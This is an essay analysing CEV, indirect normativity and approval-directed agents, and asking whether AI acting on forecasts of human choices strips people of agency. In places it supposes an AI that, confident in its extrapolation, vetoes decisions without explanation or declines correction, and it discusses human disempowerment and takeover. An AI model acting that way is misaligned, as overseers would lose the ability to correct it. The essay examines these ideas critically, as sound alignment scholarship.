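According to Arbital, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence, which should carry out limited tasks instead. People might agree in advance to try CEV with a second system, after the first has removed the immediate danger. Designers would probably need a system that learns goals, a system on top of it that understands what people mean by their instructions, and CEV on top of both.

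In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky was even more doubtful. He wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate. By baseline humans he means people of ordinary intelligence.

The note concerns a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out in one method of combining wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a simulated parliament in which delegates for different views bargain with each other. If they fail to agree, one delegate, picked at random, gets to decide everything. Suppose 1% of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Without a deal, the others can expect

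0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand almost the whole future in exchange for doing no harm. A different rule for failed negotiations would take this power away from them, although nobody's wishes would have changed.

### Christiano's two proposals

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state an extrapolated goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying what is good by describing how to find out. In Christiano's version, a mathematical model of a person reflects for an extremely long time in a simulated environment, with powerful computers to help, and then produces a way of scoring possible futures. The AI tries to bring about the future that scores highest. It can estimate the simulation's output without running the whole simulation.

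Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to AI control.

His later proposal, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, is much closer to ordinary life. An AI called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Before each decision, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, say for a few hours. Then it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually rate anything and doesn't need to be present.

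The result depends on how Hugh would use the rating scale, as well as on what he wants. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge or wait, and Hugh wants to avoid falling into the river. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge would collapse, and believes Hugh would know whether the bridge was safe. If Hugh would give 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give 0.995 to waiting when the bridge was safe, and keep his other ratings the same, the expected rating for waiting is about 0.995, so Arthur waits.

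In high-stakes situations, Christiano would have Arthur consult the real Hugh even when it already knows what he wants. Arthur could be just as confident if it were wrong about Hugh, and routinely asking him would reveal the mistake.

### What the result depends on

| | CEV | Indirect normativity | Approval-directed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present minds | Everyone alive | The person modelled | The overseer |
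| What designers decide | The four conditions, how far to extrapolate and how to combine wishes | The surroundings, the help available and the length of reflection | How long the overseer would think and how he would rate |
| Order of arguments | The AI should detect its effect and keep options open | Could decide the final output | Has less effect over a few hours |
| Choices by living people | Perhaps one yes or no at the start, with votes later | None once the AI starts | The overseer can answer questions and supply ratings |

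Designers even have to choose whose minds the system starts from. Arbital defends starting with everyone alive because this is a simple place to draw the line and includes everyone who could object to the project. One reader commented that the case is just as good for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their current influence.

The search for agreement creates another puzzle. Suppose everyone would favour the square after enough reflection, whatever they think now. An AI following ideal reflection would then reach the same verdict from a neighbouring district's records as from the residents' own, just as a system that ignored the residents would. It would be right about everyone in both districts, but their present opinions would have made no difference.

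The verdict would still depend on human nature, since creatures with different drives would presumably have reached a different conclusion. Yudkowsky wants this kind of dependence. He says he would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, because he would feel he had participated, but he guesses that CEV could work without it. If reflection left people divided, their individual differences would matter more, and so would the designers' rules for combining their views.

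### Nobody to check against

A digital twin's owner can show whether its prediction was right by actually choosing, but no one can check what the plumber would want after 500 years of ideal reflection, because he will never go through it. Even if the district paid him to study markets and moral philosophy for ten years and then vote, his vote would not test the prediction, because it could depend on the limits of his memory, the order in which he read the books, and events in his life such as a divorce.

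Yudkowsky wants to set up the extrapolation so that its result is a matter of fact that an AI can estimate. That seems possible in principle. If designers specified every detail of a process of reflection, it would have some result, even if nobody ever ran it. But an AI could still misjudge that result, or judge it correctly when the process itself was badly designed. Running the process perfectly would reveal a misjudgment, but it wouldn't fix a bad design.

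The second mistake is hard even to define if, as some philosophers hold, ideal reflection determines what is good. *Against utilitarianism* explains that these philosophers think of the ideal response "as constituting the relevant normative fact", not as tracking an independent truth. On this view, the square is good for the plumber because his ideal self would want it. His ideal self is therefore unlike an expert witness, whose testimony is correct only if it matches what happened.

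crazy88 and the co-author point out that CEV doesn't need such a strong claim. It can be a method for finding out roughly what people value, and a rough method may be good enough. That makes small errors tolerable, but it doesn't give anyone a way to measure them.

Shorter extrapolations are easier to test. The district could predict how 50 residents would vote after a weekend of talks and reading, then hold the weekend and count their votes. Hugh could spend a few hours considering some of Arthur's decisions. If the AI predicted people's views well after a weekend, a month and a year, we could have some confidence in its forecasts for ten years. The tests would still be little evidence that it could forecast 500 years ahead, because by then the person would have changed in ways that no participant in the tests had.

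### The same books in a different order

Suppose the AI extrapolates the plumber's view of the square by having a simulated version of him read two honest books. One argues that towns decline without trade and presents good evidence that people complain about almost every change and later get used to it. The other argues that a street belongs mainly to the people who live there and presents good evidence that traders exaggerate how much business a market will bring. Each book gives him a reason to discount some of the evidence in the other.

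Suppose a book moves him six points if he reads it with an open mind, but only three if he has already learned to discount its evidence. He supports the square if his total is positive.

| Which book he reads first | Effect of the trade book | Effect of the street book | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | +6 | −3 | +3 | Build it |
| Street | +3 | −6 | −3 | Keep the car park |

Both versions of the plumber have read every page, and neither has made an obvious mistake. Rereading the books wouldn't make them agree if each kept judging the evidence by the standards he learned from the book he read first.

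A very careful reader might notice that the order was an accident and decide to treat the books equally. But if he discounts both, the total is 3 − 3 = 0, and if he discounts neither, it is 6 − 6 = 0, so he still has to make up his mind even though he knows everything in the books.

The effect could be large across the district. Suppose 300 residents would support the square in either order, 250 would oppose it in either order, and 450 would follow whichever book they read first. The square wins by 750 to 250 if everyone starts with the trade book, and loses by 700 to 300 if everyone starts with the street book. An AI that used only one reading order could present either result as the residents' considered view.

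CEV addresses this in theory. If the results vary widely, the AI should keep the options open, so the district would hold a vote. But the AI has to try different orders to find that variation. Twenty books can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways, so designers would have to decide which orders to sample and how much disagreement is enough to let people decide for themselves.

Writers on CEV accept that such effects occur. Yudkowsky says that if Fred had years of education, he would write a different AI depending on chance events. Arbital discusses a woman who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help her is to work out what she would ask for after someone explained that her preferences are circular. If her answer varied widely depending on the explanation, the AI could fall back on something simpler, such as letting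 her choose her own topping.

A defender can add that it may not matter which of several good futures people get. That is a fair reply to someone who fears an awful result, but it doesn't help the 450 residents who want to know whether the square was their own choice or a result of a designer's reading list.

### Too many ideal selves

A person can have several ideal selves because they could learn things in different orders, and also because they change over time. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that defining a person's well-being by what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. One of Sobel's objections, as crazy88 and their co-author explain, is that people's outlooks change as they age. The plumber's ideal self at 25 may want the square for its nightlife, while his ideal self at 70 wants quiet. Picking one age seems arbitrary, averaging the selves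 requires a way to weigh them against each other, and assuming that they would all agree requires an argument.

Sobel also doubts that a single ideal self could gain the necessary experience. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgment of another. Someone who has spent thirty years as a monk probably can't try the life of a market trader with an open mind. The ideal self might therefore need to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel argues that the recovered memories might seem quite different, or that the process might drive the person mad.

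To avoid this, crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with one another. None of them would have to lose memories. For instance, the plumber's older selves could give up the nightlife in exchange for a quiet Sunday if the younger ones cared less about Sundays.

The parliament gives the AI a way to reach an answer, but somebody still has to choose its members. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that if most possible lives would drive a person insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Excluding the mad versions would require a definition of sanity, and the actual plumber might think that some of the versions who meet it are mad.

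An AI can't ask a person's ideal self what counts as ideal, because it needs that definition before it can work out what the ideal self would say. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an invented word, noting that you cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. He would start from the person's present judgment, work out what they would count as wise if they knew a little more, then repeat the question for that slightly wiser person. This avoids the circularity, but a small difference in the first few steps could change the result.

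It is also hard to say which steps are legitimate. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* would let a person consider more arguments as long as the arguments aren't "hacking my brain". Suppose the simulated plumber spends a year with a charming group of market enthusiasts and comes out devoted to their cause. He now calls the year an education, though he might have called it brainwashing beforehand. The AI could check a new belief about how many parking spaces are empty against the ticket records, but it has no such records for what he ought to care about.

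### A self that the person would not recognise

Suppose that after 500 years of simulated study, the ideal plumber wants a large brass bowl behind the library instead of cars or stalls. The actual plumber asks why, and nobody can give him a reason he understands. The method treats the bowl as what he would want, but he no more feels that he chose it than if a stranger had sent it. He has to walk past it every morning, and the ideal plumber's agreement is at most hypothetical consent.

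Christiano has a similar worry about his 2012 proposal, which he says in Arbital relies on a "truly outlandish" process of reflection. Such long reflection might change the simulated person's priorities. He might stop caring about the real world or realize that he was living in a simulation. Christiano considers this much less of a problem if the person would think for only a few hours at his own desk.

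In Sobel's bleaker version of the worry, an ideal self used to extraordinary knowledge and ability might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. A reader's comment on Arbital suggests giving the ideal self only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time, so that it would see the person as having more to learn rather than as beyond hope.

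Yudkowsky's rules about distance would probably prevent the brass bowl, because distant selves can veto far more easily than they can demand. But vetoes also take decisions away from people. If the residents voted for the square and their distant selves would predictably regret it, the AI might stop the builders without giving a reason. Yudkowsky guesses that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they need to work out their own philosophies. An AI that was sure of its extrapolation might also see no reason to accept correction, which is the problem of fully updated deference again.

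He thinks such an AI would have no moral authority and that people wouldn't have to agree with it. He would keep making his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote". He also warns that people can't get every answer by consulting their extrapolated selves, because those selves would then have to consult someone else too. Eventually one of the simulated people has to make up their own mind. The actual plumber can do that now, and even if he learned exactly what his ideal self wanted, he would still have to decide whether to care about it.

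Gradual change might reduce the sense of alienation. A six-year-old would find many of her adult self's concerns baffling, yet the adult rarely feels that a stranger has replaced the child she was. Christiano similarly hopes to begin with simple overseers and have them approve more capable ones in small steps. But the girl lives through her changes and can resist some of them, whereas the plumber would learn about his changes only when the bowl arrived.

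### Can a model grow up?

CEV and indirect normativity also assume that an AI can change a model of a person in roughly the way that experience would change the person. Predicting the plumber's present votes perfectly doesn't show that a model can do this. The model might succeed because it has learned that van owners like parking, and more facts and time might only make it better at finding places to park. The plumber himself might meet someone, lose someone, or get bored with arguing about parking, and come to care about something new.

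The simulated surroundings also affect what the simulated person concludes. Suppose the designers believe that shops always close when a town removes parking, and they adjust their simulation until it looks realistic to them. Shops in the simulation will then close whenever parking disappears. After decades of careful observation, the simulated plumber will agree with the designers, who may take this as independent support for their view.

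Arbital suggests that designers might handle such problems by first building a system that understands what people mean and then telling it to carry out CEV. That could clear up ambiguous wording, but only if the designers have something definite in mind. If they don't know which experiences make a person wiser and which only make him different, the system won't find the answer by studying what they meant.

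Yudkowsky intends CEV to fail early and harmlessly if a machine can't predict human moral judgments. That would catch a model that predicts people badly as they are now, but it might miss one that predicts them well today and then extrapolates their growth wrongly, because nobody would have met the matured person to compare it with. A better safeguard would be to follow real residents for several years and check whether their models' judgments changed in the same ways as their own, though this would still cover only the kinds of growth that people actually go through.

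### Deferring to a better-informed self

The best defence of extrapolation is that everyone already relies on it. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, so you bring lemonade because you think your friend would have asked for that instead. If there were orange juice but it was poisoned, you wouldn't bring it just because your friend had asked for it. People do something similar for themselves when they wait until morning to reply to an insulting message, expecting to know better by then.

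Yudkowsky extends this to morality. People once regarded slavery as normal, and our descendants may be equally shocked by something that seems harmless to us. The ancient Greeks would have been wrong to give an AI their own values, but might have done well to give it a way of discovering what they would think after learning more. The same argument applies to us, unless our values are already entirely right. People who disagree about morality could also agree to this approach, as two scientists can agree to an experiment while expecting opposite results.

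But the friend who gets lemonade can hand it back, and the person who waits until morning still decides what to write. Yudkowsky says that people should seldom extrapolate one another's wishes beyond what the other person would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky holds this view partly because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

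He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, which might be much better at extrapolating. The district could test this for short extrapolations, for example by showing the plumber the ticket records. If the plumber then voted for the square, he would have made the choice himself. If he still voted no, his vote would show the AI that its extrapolation was wrong. For the plumber of 500 years from now, the district would have to trust that the AI's judgment was better.

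## If the predictions were perfect, what would people lose by not choosing?

Suppose the district's AI correctly forecasts every ballot on the day of each vote, even the retired teacher's surprising no, and the people who run it never tamper with the result. The residents get the same 100 decisions a year that voting would have produced, and each saves about 17 hours. If they still have a reason to vote, it must come from the value of choosing itself.

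### Three reasons to want a choice

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why it is often good for people when what happens depends on how they respond to a set of options. He gives three kinds of reason and doesn't claim the list is complete.

The first reason to value choosing is that it tends to get people what they want. Scanlon calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice. He chooses from a restaurant menu because he wants food he will like, and his own choice is usually a good guide to that. It is a worse guide if he is drunk or keen to impress his companions with his French. If the cuisine is unfamiliar, he might get a better dinner by letting friends who know it order for him.

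Perfect prediction removes this reason for choosing. If an AI orders the dish Scanlon would have ordered, he gets the same dinner without having to choose it. But if he would have shown off by ordering something far too hot for him, the AI orders that too. To avoid this, it would have to predict what he will enjoy instead of what he will choose, and the two can differ, as they do for the plumber and the car park.

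The second reason is that a choice can express something about the person who makes it. Scanlon calls this the choice's demonstrative value, or its representative value in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be better at picking something she likes. The present has a special meaning if it reflects his feelings for her and his thoughts about the occasion.

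The third is symbolic. When people normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent, losing that choice suggests that a person is incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if it turned out worse, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food.

### The present from the machine

Imagine a husband who would have spent three Saturdays in junk shops before finding a green teapot like the one his wife's grandmother owned. His AI predicts this and buys the teapot on the first Saturday. He watches football for three weekends instead, and on their anniversary his wife unwraps the same present he would have given her.

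She can still learn a good deal about him from the teapot. If he had forgotten the grandmother's kitchen, the AI would have predicted a different present, so the teapot is evidence that he remembers it. But Scanlon also describes a wish to see one's qualities "realized in action". The husband would have given up three Saturdays for her, but because the AI acted on its prediction, he never did, and he can't tell her where the teapot was found.

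Convention may explain some of her disappointment. If everyone's presents came from forecasts, couples might stop reading much into them and show affection in other ways. The husband could have spent the three Saturdays with his wife, which she might have liked better than a teapot. So people lose something by leaving a choice to the machine only when the choosing itself matters, which is usually true of presents but rarely of light bulbs.

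Scanlon wants to furnish his own flat, pick his own pictures and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He feels even more strongly about choosing his career and how to live. The district's 100 proposals probably also vary in how much residents would want to make the choice themselves. Few would want to express themselves by choosing a drain cover. Deciding whether to cut down a hundred-year-old tree is different, because residents who vote to keep it are doing something for the tree, which they wouldn't be doing if an accurate forecast of their vote replaced the vote itself.

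Sometimes people would rather not have a choice. Scanlon might not want to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he wants it to be clear that the result need not reflect how he weighed merit against loyalty. An AI that acted on a forecast of his decision wouldn't help him, because a friend who didn't get the job could still conclude that Scanlon would have turned him down.

Accurate predictions don't remove the symbolic reason for letting people choose either. If the AI forecast the votes of 300 tenants while the homeowners cast real ballots, the tenants would have a grievance even if every total was correct. Their grievance would be much weaker if the AI forecast everybody's vote. Scanlon similarly argues that laws restricting people for their own good are easier to justify when the tendency to choose badly is so common that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior.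 But even if everybody's vote was forecast, somebody would have decided that the district would use forecasts. If the council made that decision, the residents might reasonably ask why the councillors' choices still count.

### Nozick's result machine

In Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a person floats in a tank while electrodes give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, and she believes they are real. Nozick expects most people would not plug in for life, and concludes that something matters to them besides how their lives feel.

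He then imagines machines that might supply what is missing. If people want to be a certain kind of person, a transformation machine could first make them brave or kind, but he thinks they still wouldn't get into the tank. If they want to make a difference to the world, a result machine could produce any result they would have produced. The result machine also "injects your vector input into any joint activity". A vote is a joint activity, so the district's AI is almost a result machine.

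Nozick doesn't discuss the result machine in detail. He is disturbed most by the way all these machines live our lives for us. In 1989, he added that one of the things we want to be real is our "actually (and freely) choosing".

The district lacks much of what makes the tank repellent. The market square exists, the residents can buy cheese there, and nobody has deceived them about how it was built. All that is missing is their decision to build it. How serious that loss is seems to depend on how much of life the machine takes over. A result machine that wrote a woman's novel, brought up her children as she would have done and kept up her friendships would leave her very little to do herself, while one that looked after the drains would leave her life much as it was. Nozick accepts that even a limited spell in the experience machine might be harmless or useful.

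The reluctance he relies on is evidence that people value doing things themselves, but it could have other causes. People who imagine a perfect machine may still worry that it will break, or may prefer the life they are used to.

### An agreement that nobody made

The philosopher John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they had to choose without knowing their own talents and tastes. Dworkin objects in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

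Dworkin's example is a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, he and his opponent discover that the deck is a card short. His opponent wants to abandon the hand, but Dworkin refuses because he is about to win. His opponent says that Dworkin would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the possibility before the game. That may be true, but Dworkin thinks it only draws attention to the fact that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. If he could show that it wasn't, the imaginary agreement would give him no further reason to accept it, whereas a real agreement would, even if he had misjudged his own interests when he made it.

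Suppose the square in the district costs each household £40, and a resident who supported it changes her mind. If there was a vote, the council can remind her that she voted for it. If the council acted on a forecast instead, it can tell her that the square is worth £40, but she can dispute that. It can also tell her that she would have voted yes, and she can agree but point out that she never actually voted.

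But Dworkin allows an exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion. If the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, it matters that he would have consented at the time. Dworkin says the patient "has lost nothing" by not being consulted. He contrasts this with a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted on Monday.

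When the AI uses a perfect forecast for 1 May on 1 May, the case is more like the transfusion than the painting. Dworkin's argument is therefore a weaker objection to the district's forecasts than it first appears. It applies more strongly to the use of extrapolated choices, because the AI is then holding people to what they would say in circumstances very different from their own.

But the exception covers a man who couldn't answer, and the residents can. Like patients who are awake, they have a fair complaint if nobody asks them, even when the forecast is right.

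They would also find it harder to answer for what the district does. Scanlon, discussing moral criticism in the same lectures, says that a person sees a decision as her own when it responded to her assessment of the reasons. That is why others can ask her to explain it and she can ask herself whether she still agrees. A woman who ate her lunch under the old tree every day might ask her neighbours why they had it cut down. If they had voted, each supporter could give her a reason, apologise or think again. If the AI had acted on a forecast of their votes, they could tell her how they would have weighed her lunches against the market, but none of them had actually weighed the two.

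### Options that nobody would take

A prisoner who comes to like his cell still isn't free, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. On Pettit's account, a person is free only if she would get her way whatever she preferred, without depending on anyone else's goodwill.

A perfect forecast can do well on the first requirement. If 560 residents want the square and get it, the car park was still in a sense available, because the AI would have kept it if enough of them had wanted it. (Someone who thinks only causes matter would add that nobody could have kept it by deciding to on the day.) Accuracy makes no difference to the second requirement. Two districts could have perfect forecasts for a year and make the same 100 decisions. In one, the operator may overrule any forecast he dislikes, but this year he liked them all. In the other, no operator has that power, and the residents can switch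 the AI off each January. On Pettit's account only the second district is free, and nobody could tell that from the list of decisions.

A resident who cares only about results may ask why she should mind a power that nobody used. One practical reason is that next year's operator may be less agreeable. Pettit's answer is that she already lives by the operator's permission, even when the results are good. This argument probably won't persuade people who aren't bothered by that dependence, though many of them would object to an employer reading their letters, even if the employer approved of everything in them.

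### The case for handing it over

Someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will see the district's votes as a time-consuming way to find out what people want. Together the residents spend nearly 17,000 hours a year on these votes, about as much as nine or ten full-time jobs. If the AI can get the same results without the votes, residents could spend that time sleeping or with their children.

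Sunstein holds that the case for making people choose depends largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors:

total cost = trouble of deciding + losses from wrong decisions

A perfect forecast reproduces the residents' mistakes, so it leaves the second part unchanged, but it reduces the first part from ten minutes to zero. By this measure, the forecast is better for every proposal on the list. Sunstein also argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic. A district would be doing this if it made the plumber study drain covers to improve his character.

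People gladly hand over some decisions. Scanlon lets his friends order for him, many couples leave holiday decisions to whichever partner minds less, and some patients want the doctor to decide. Being spared a choice can be a relief, and it would be for many relatives who have to decide about a ventilator.

Someone who thinks that what matters is satisfying preferences can explain even the teapot case. If the husband would rather search for the present himself, that is one of his preferences, so a perfect predictor serving all his preferences would let him search. In the district, it would decide on the drain covers itself and put the tree to a vote. Scanlon notes that some drivers resent even the brief buzzer that reminds them to put on a seat belt, while he considers the loss of that choice trivial. A good enough predictor could allow for such differences by leaving each person as many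 choices as they wanted.

This is a powerful reply, but it leaves two disagreements. The first is about people who don't want to choose at all. Nozick says that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", so on his view a resident who happily never decided anything again would be missing something good. Someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter has to say that she is missing nothing. They can't settle this by pointing to what she wants, because they already agree about that.

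The second concerns who decides which choices to hand over. When Scanlon's friends order for him, he has passed them the menu. If the AI predicts that the plumber would be happy to stop voting and so stops sending him ballots, he hasn't handed over that choice. Dworkin's argument applies here too, because a correct prediction that the residents would appoint the AI does not appoint it. The people in these examples who gladly delegate have each actually chosen to do so, and can change their minds.

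### No answer until somebody asks

The argument for handing over decisions depends on residents already having preferences for the AI to satisfy, and on many local questions they may not. A nurse who moved to the district in April has never thought about the car park. If she received a ballot, she would walk past the library, remember the Saturday market in the town where she grew up, and vote yes. The AI correctly predicts this. But when the builders arrive on 1 May, she has no preference for a market square, though she would have formed one if somebody had asked her.

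Saying that the square satisfies the nurse's preference is therefore misleading. It matches a preference she would have had, and a different question might have led her to form a different one. Had the ballot asked whether to keep 40 parking spaces for carers and disabled visitors, she would have thought about her patients and voted to keep them. Both forecasts are correct, so the AI, or whoever instructs it, has to decide which ballot to imagine sending her. Somebody has to word a real ballot too, but then her neighbours can complain that the question is slanted, and she can hear their complaints.

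Some preferences surely exist before any deliberation. A man who has drunk tea every morning for forty years doesn't need to deliberate to want tea. A defender of forecasts can say that the voter's fondness for markets was likewise there all along, and the ballot would only have brought it out. This is less convincing when a person has several conflicting concerns and has never had to rank them. Deliberating then partly means deciding how much each one should count, and until she has done that, there may be nothing in her to forecast except how the deliberation would go.

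Choices also affect later choices. Scanlon says that when people reflect critically on what they do, they treat their earlier conclusions as relevant to later decisions unless they have overruled them. If one copy of the district votes and another relies on perfect forecasts, both build the square in the first year. In the voting district, some of the losers learn how the parking budget works, and some of the winners feel they ought to make the market a success. The other district has no winners or losers, because nobody there argued about the square.

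Five years later, both districts consider closing the high street to cars. The first votes 540 to 460 in favour. In the second, the AI forecasts 470 for and 530 against. The forecast is perfect, because the residents would now vote exactly that way. But some of them would have held different views if they had spent those five years voting. An AI can therefore predict every resident's vote correctly each time and still lead the district to decisions it would not have reached by voting throughout.

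The voting district isn't necessarily better off. Five years of campaigns might have made its residents stubborn, and the others may have used their free time to learn Italian or join a choir, which changes people too. The objection is also stronger for some decisions than others, because someone who hands over her choice of career gives up far more than someone who hands over her choice of bin.

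### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control when it doesn't improve their results. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes an experiment in which people could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly.

A 2012 version of the paper by Owens and colleagues reports an experiment with 108 participants. In the main versions of the experiment, each participant looked at logic questions from her own quiz and her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that she would answer hers correctly and that he would answer his correctly. She then chose, several times, between $20 if she got one of her questions right and $20 if her partner got one of his right, with both estimates shown on the screen. If she had put her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 56%, betting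 on herself would be worth $10 on average and betting on him $11.20, so she would give up $1.20, or about 11%, by choosing herself.

The estimates had to come first because people who overrate themselves will bet on themselves even if they don't care about control. Given what the participants believed, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had only wanted money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

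The participants bet on their own performance, and some of them may have wanted the satisfaction of earning the money by being clever. A resident who votes for a market square isn't showing any skill, so the district's residents would lose something slightly different from what the participants paid for.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came closer to measuring the value of the decision itself. They gave one member of each pair of participants the right to make a decision that affected both. She could keep that right or hand it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort he would have to put in before she would let him decide. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to her. The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same prizes and chances but nothing to decide, and asked how much each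 lottery was worth to her.

Suppose she values the lottery that matches handing over the decision at 55 and the one that matches keeping control at 48. She treated the two options as equal when keeping control came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth the difference, 7, to her. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond anything it earned them.

Both experiments involved human partners, and people might feel differently about a machine. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a study in which participants disliked having other people affect their payoffs. If people were paying to avoid that influence, they might mind an AI less, or they might see the company behind it as another person interfering.

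In one survey, Sunstein described a bookseller that knew which books customers would buy, sent them, and charged their credit cards, though customers could return anything they didn't want. He asked people whether they would sign up, and 41% said yes. When he asked a nationwide sample about a seller that enrolled customers without their consent, 71% disapproved. People seem to care about deciding for themselves whether a seller can predict their choices, even if many would agree to it.

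Dayton Daily News' *Thoughts on predictive shopping?* reports that only about 30% of Sunstein's respondents liked the idea of a home monitor that bought things like soap and toilet paper without their explicit approval, even though these goods express less of a person's taste than books do. Some may have objected to the monitor itself. Others may have doubted that it would buy the right amount, since it is hard to make survey respondents believe a prediction is perfect by telling them to.

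In the 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues, which used a working AI, people also preferred taking part to having an agent speak for them, even though they generally thought the agent was accurate. Together with the betting results, this suggests that people want some part in producing outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, and that many will give up a little money for it.

How much residents would give up to keep choosing is a different question from how much choosing is worth. If every resident would sell her right to vote for £50, the district would know its price, but most democracies still ban buying votes. If residents would pay nothing to keep voting, Nozick could still think they were making a mistake, while someone who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters would end the voting.

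*Don't patronize me!* reports that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2016 that people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result. The district could apply this by letting each resident move the forecast total up or down by a hundredth of a vote. If all 1,000 pushed in the same direction, the total would shift by ten votes. If this made them content, someone who cared only about their preferences would have no further objection to the forecasts, but Pettit would still want to know who had set the limit at a hundredth.

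## Would a world run on predictions of us be one in which humanity had lost its influence?

A district that regretted its choice of AI could appeal to the rest of the country. Suppose instead that AI systems everywhere ran trade, courts, research and defence on accurate forecasts of what people would choose, so that there was nowhere to appeal to. People would be healthy and would mostly get their way. Would this still be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction?

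Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who suggested the simulated parliament, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive, but not disasters from which they could recover, such as a brutal regime that collapses after ten years.

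The philosopher Toby Ord similarly groups extinction with other ways humanity could permanently lose its entire potential. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book *The Precipice*, contrasts people, who can choose their future, with chimpanzees and blackbirds, which can't. Ord is mostly concerned with an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they have nothing left to do. He treats this kind of disempowerment as close to the best case if an attempt to give an AI human values fails.

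Whether a world run on predictions fits these definitions depends on what "potential" means. If it means the good things that could still happen, people may have lost none of it, since the AI will cure malaria if they would choose to. If it means what people could still bring about by their own decisions, they have lost nearly all of it.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose a future that people run themselves has a 70% chance of being worth 100, a future run on predictions of their choices has a 95% chance of being worth 90, and either is otherwise worth nothing. The first has an expected value of 70 and the second 85.5. The second therefore looks better, but this depends on the figure of 90, which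 already includes a judgment about how much it matters that people no longer make the choices. Anyone who would lower that figure below about 74 for this reason should prefer the first future.

### If everyone fell asleep

Suppose that on the night of 1 April, all 1,000 residents of the district fall into a dreamless sleep and don't wake up. The AI can carry on as before, because it collected its records in March and machines do the building and cleaning. On 1 May the building machines arrive behind the library, and by summer they have built a market square that nobody uses.

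For the first year, the AI makes exactly the decisions it would have made if everyone had been awake, because it works from the same records. If the district had held votes instead, its decisions would have stopped on the first day. Under the AI, the residents would not have changed which proposals passed that year by being awake. They would have bought the cheese and enjoyed the shade of any tree that survived, so the decisions would have been good or bad for someone.

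A difference appears the following March, by which time residents who were awake would have filed new petitions and received new parking fines. The district could measure this difference without putting anyone to sleep. Each year, it could compare the decisions of a frozen copy of the AI's models with those of models built from fresh records. If the decisions differed on 3 proposals in 100 after one year and 15 in 100 after five, the residents would have changed the decisions on those proposals by going on with their lives.

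This comparison can understate people's contribution. In a year when nobody changes their mind, the frozen and fresh models will agree about everything, but so would last year's ballots and this year's, and voters still have influence in such a year. To find out what the residents contribute, we also have to ask what would have happened if they had changed their minds.

### Awake, but only as a source of data

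Now suppose the residents are awake and the AI updates its models of them every week, but nobody can overrule it. Their lives constantly affect its decisions, but so does the rain, because the AI reads a gauge before deciding which drains to clear. Affecting decisions in this way doesn't amount to helping run the district.

Residents, unlike the rain, have wishes that the AI tries to satisfy, which makes them more like a well-kept dog. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Elon Musk has long said superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors". If a Labrador starts to prefer the beach to the woods, a good owner notices and takes it there. The dog's preferences affect what happens every day, but it has no say in who is in charge.

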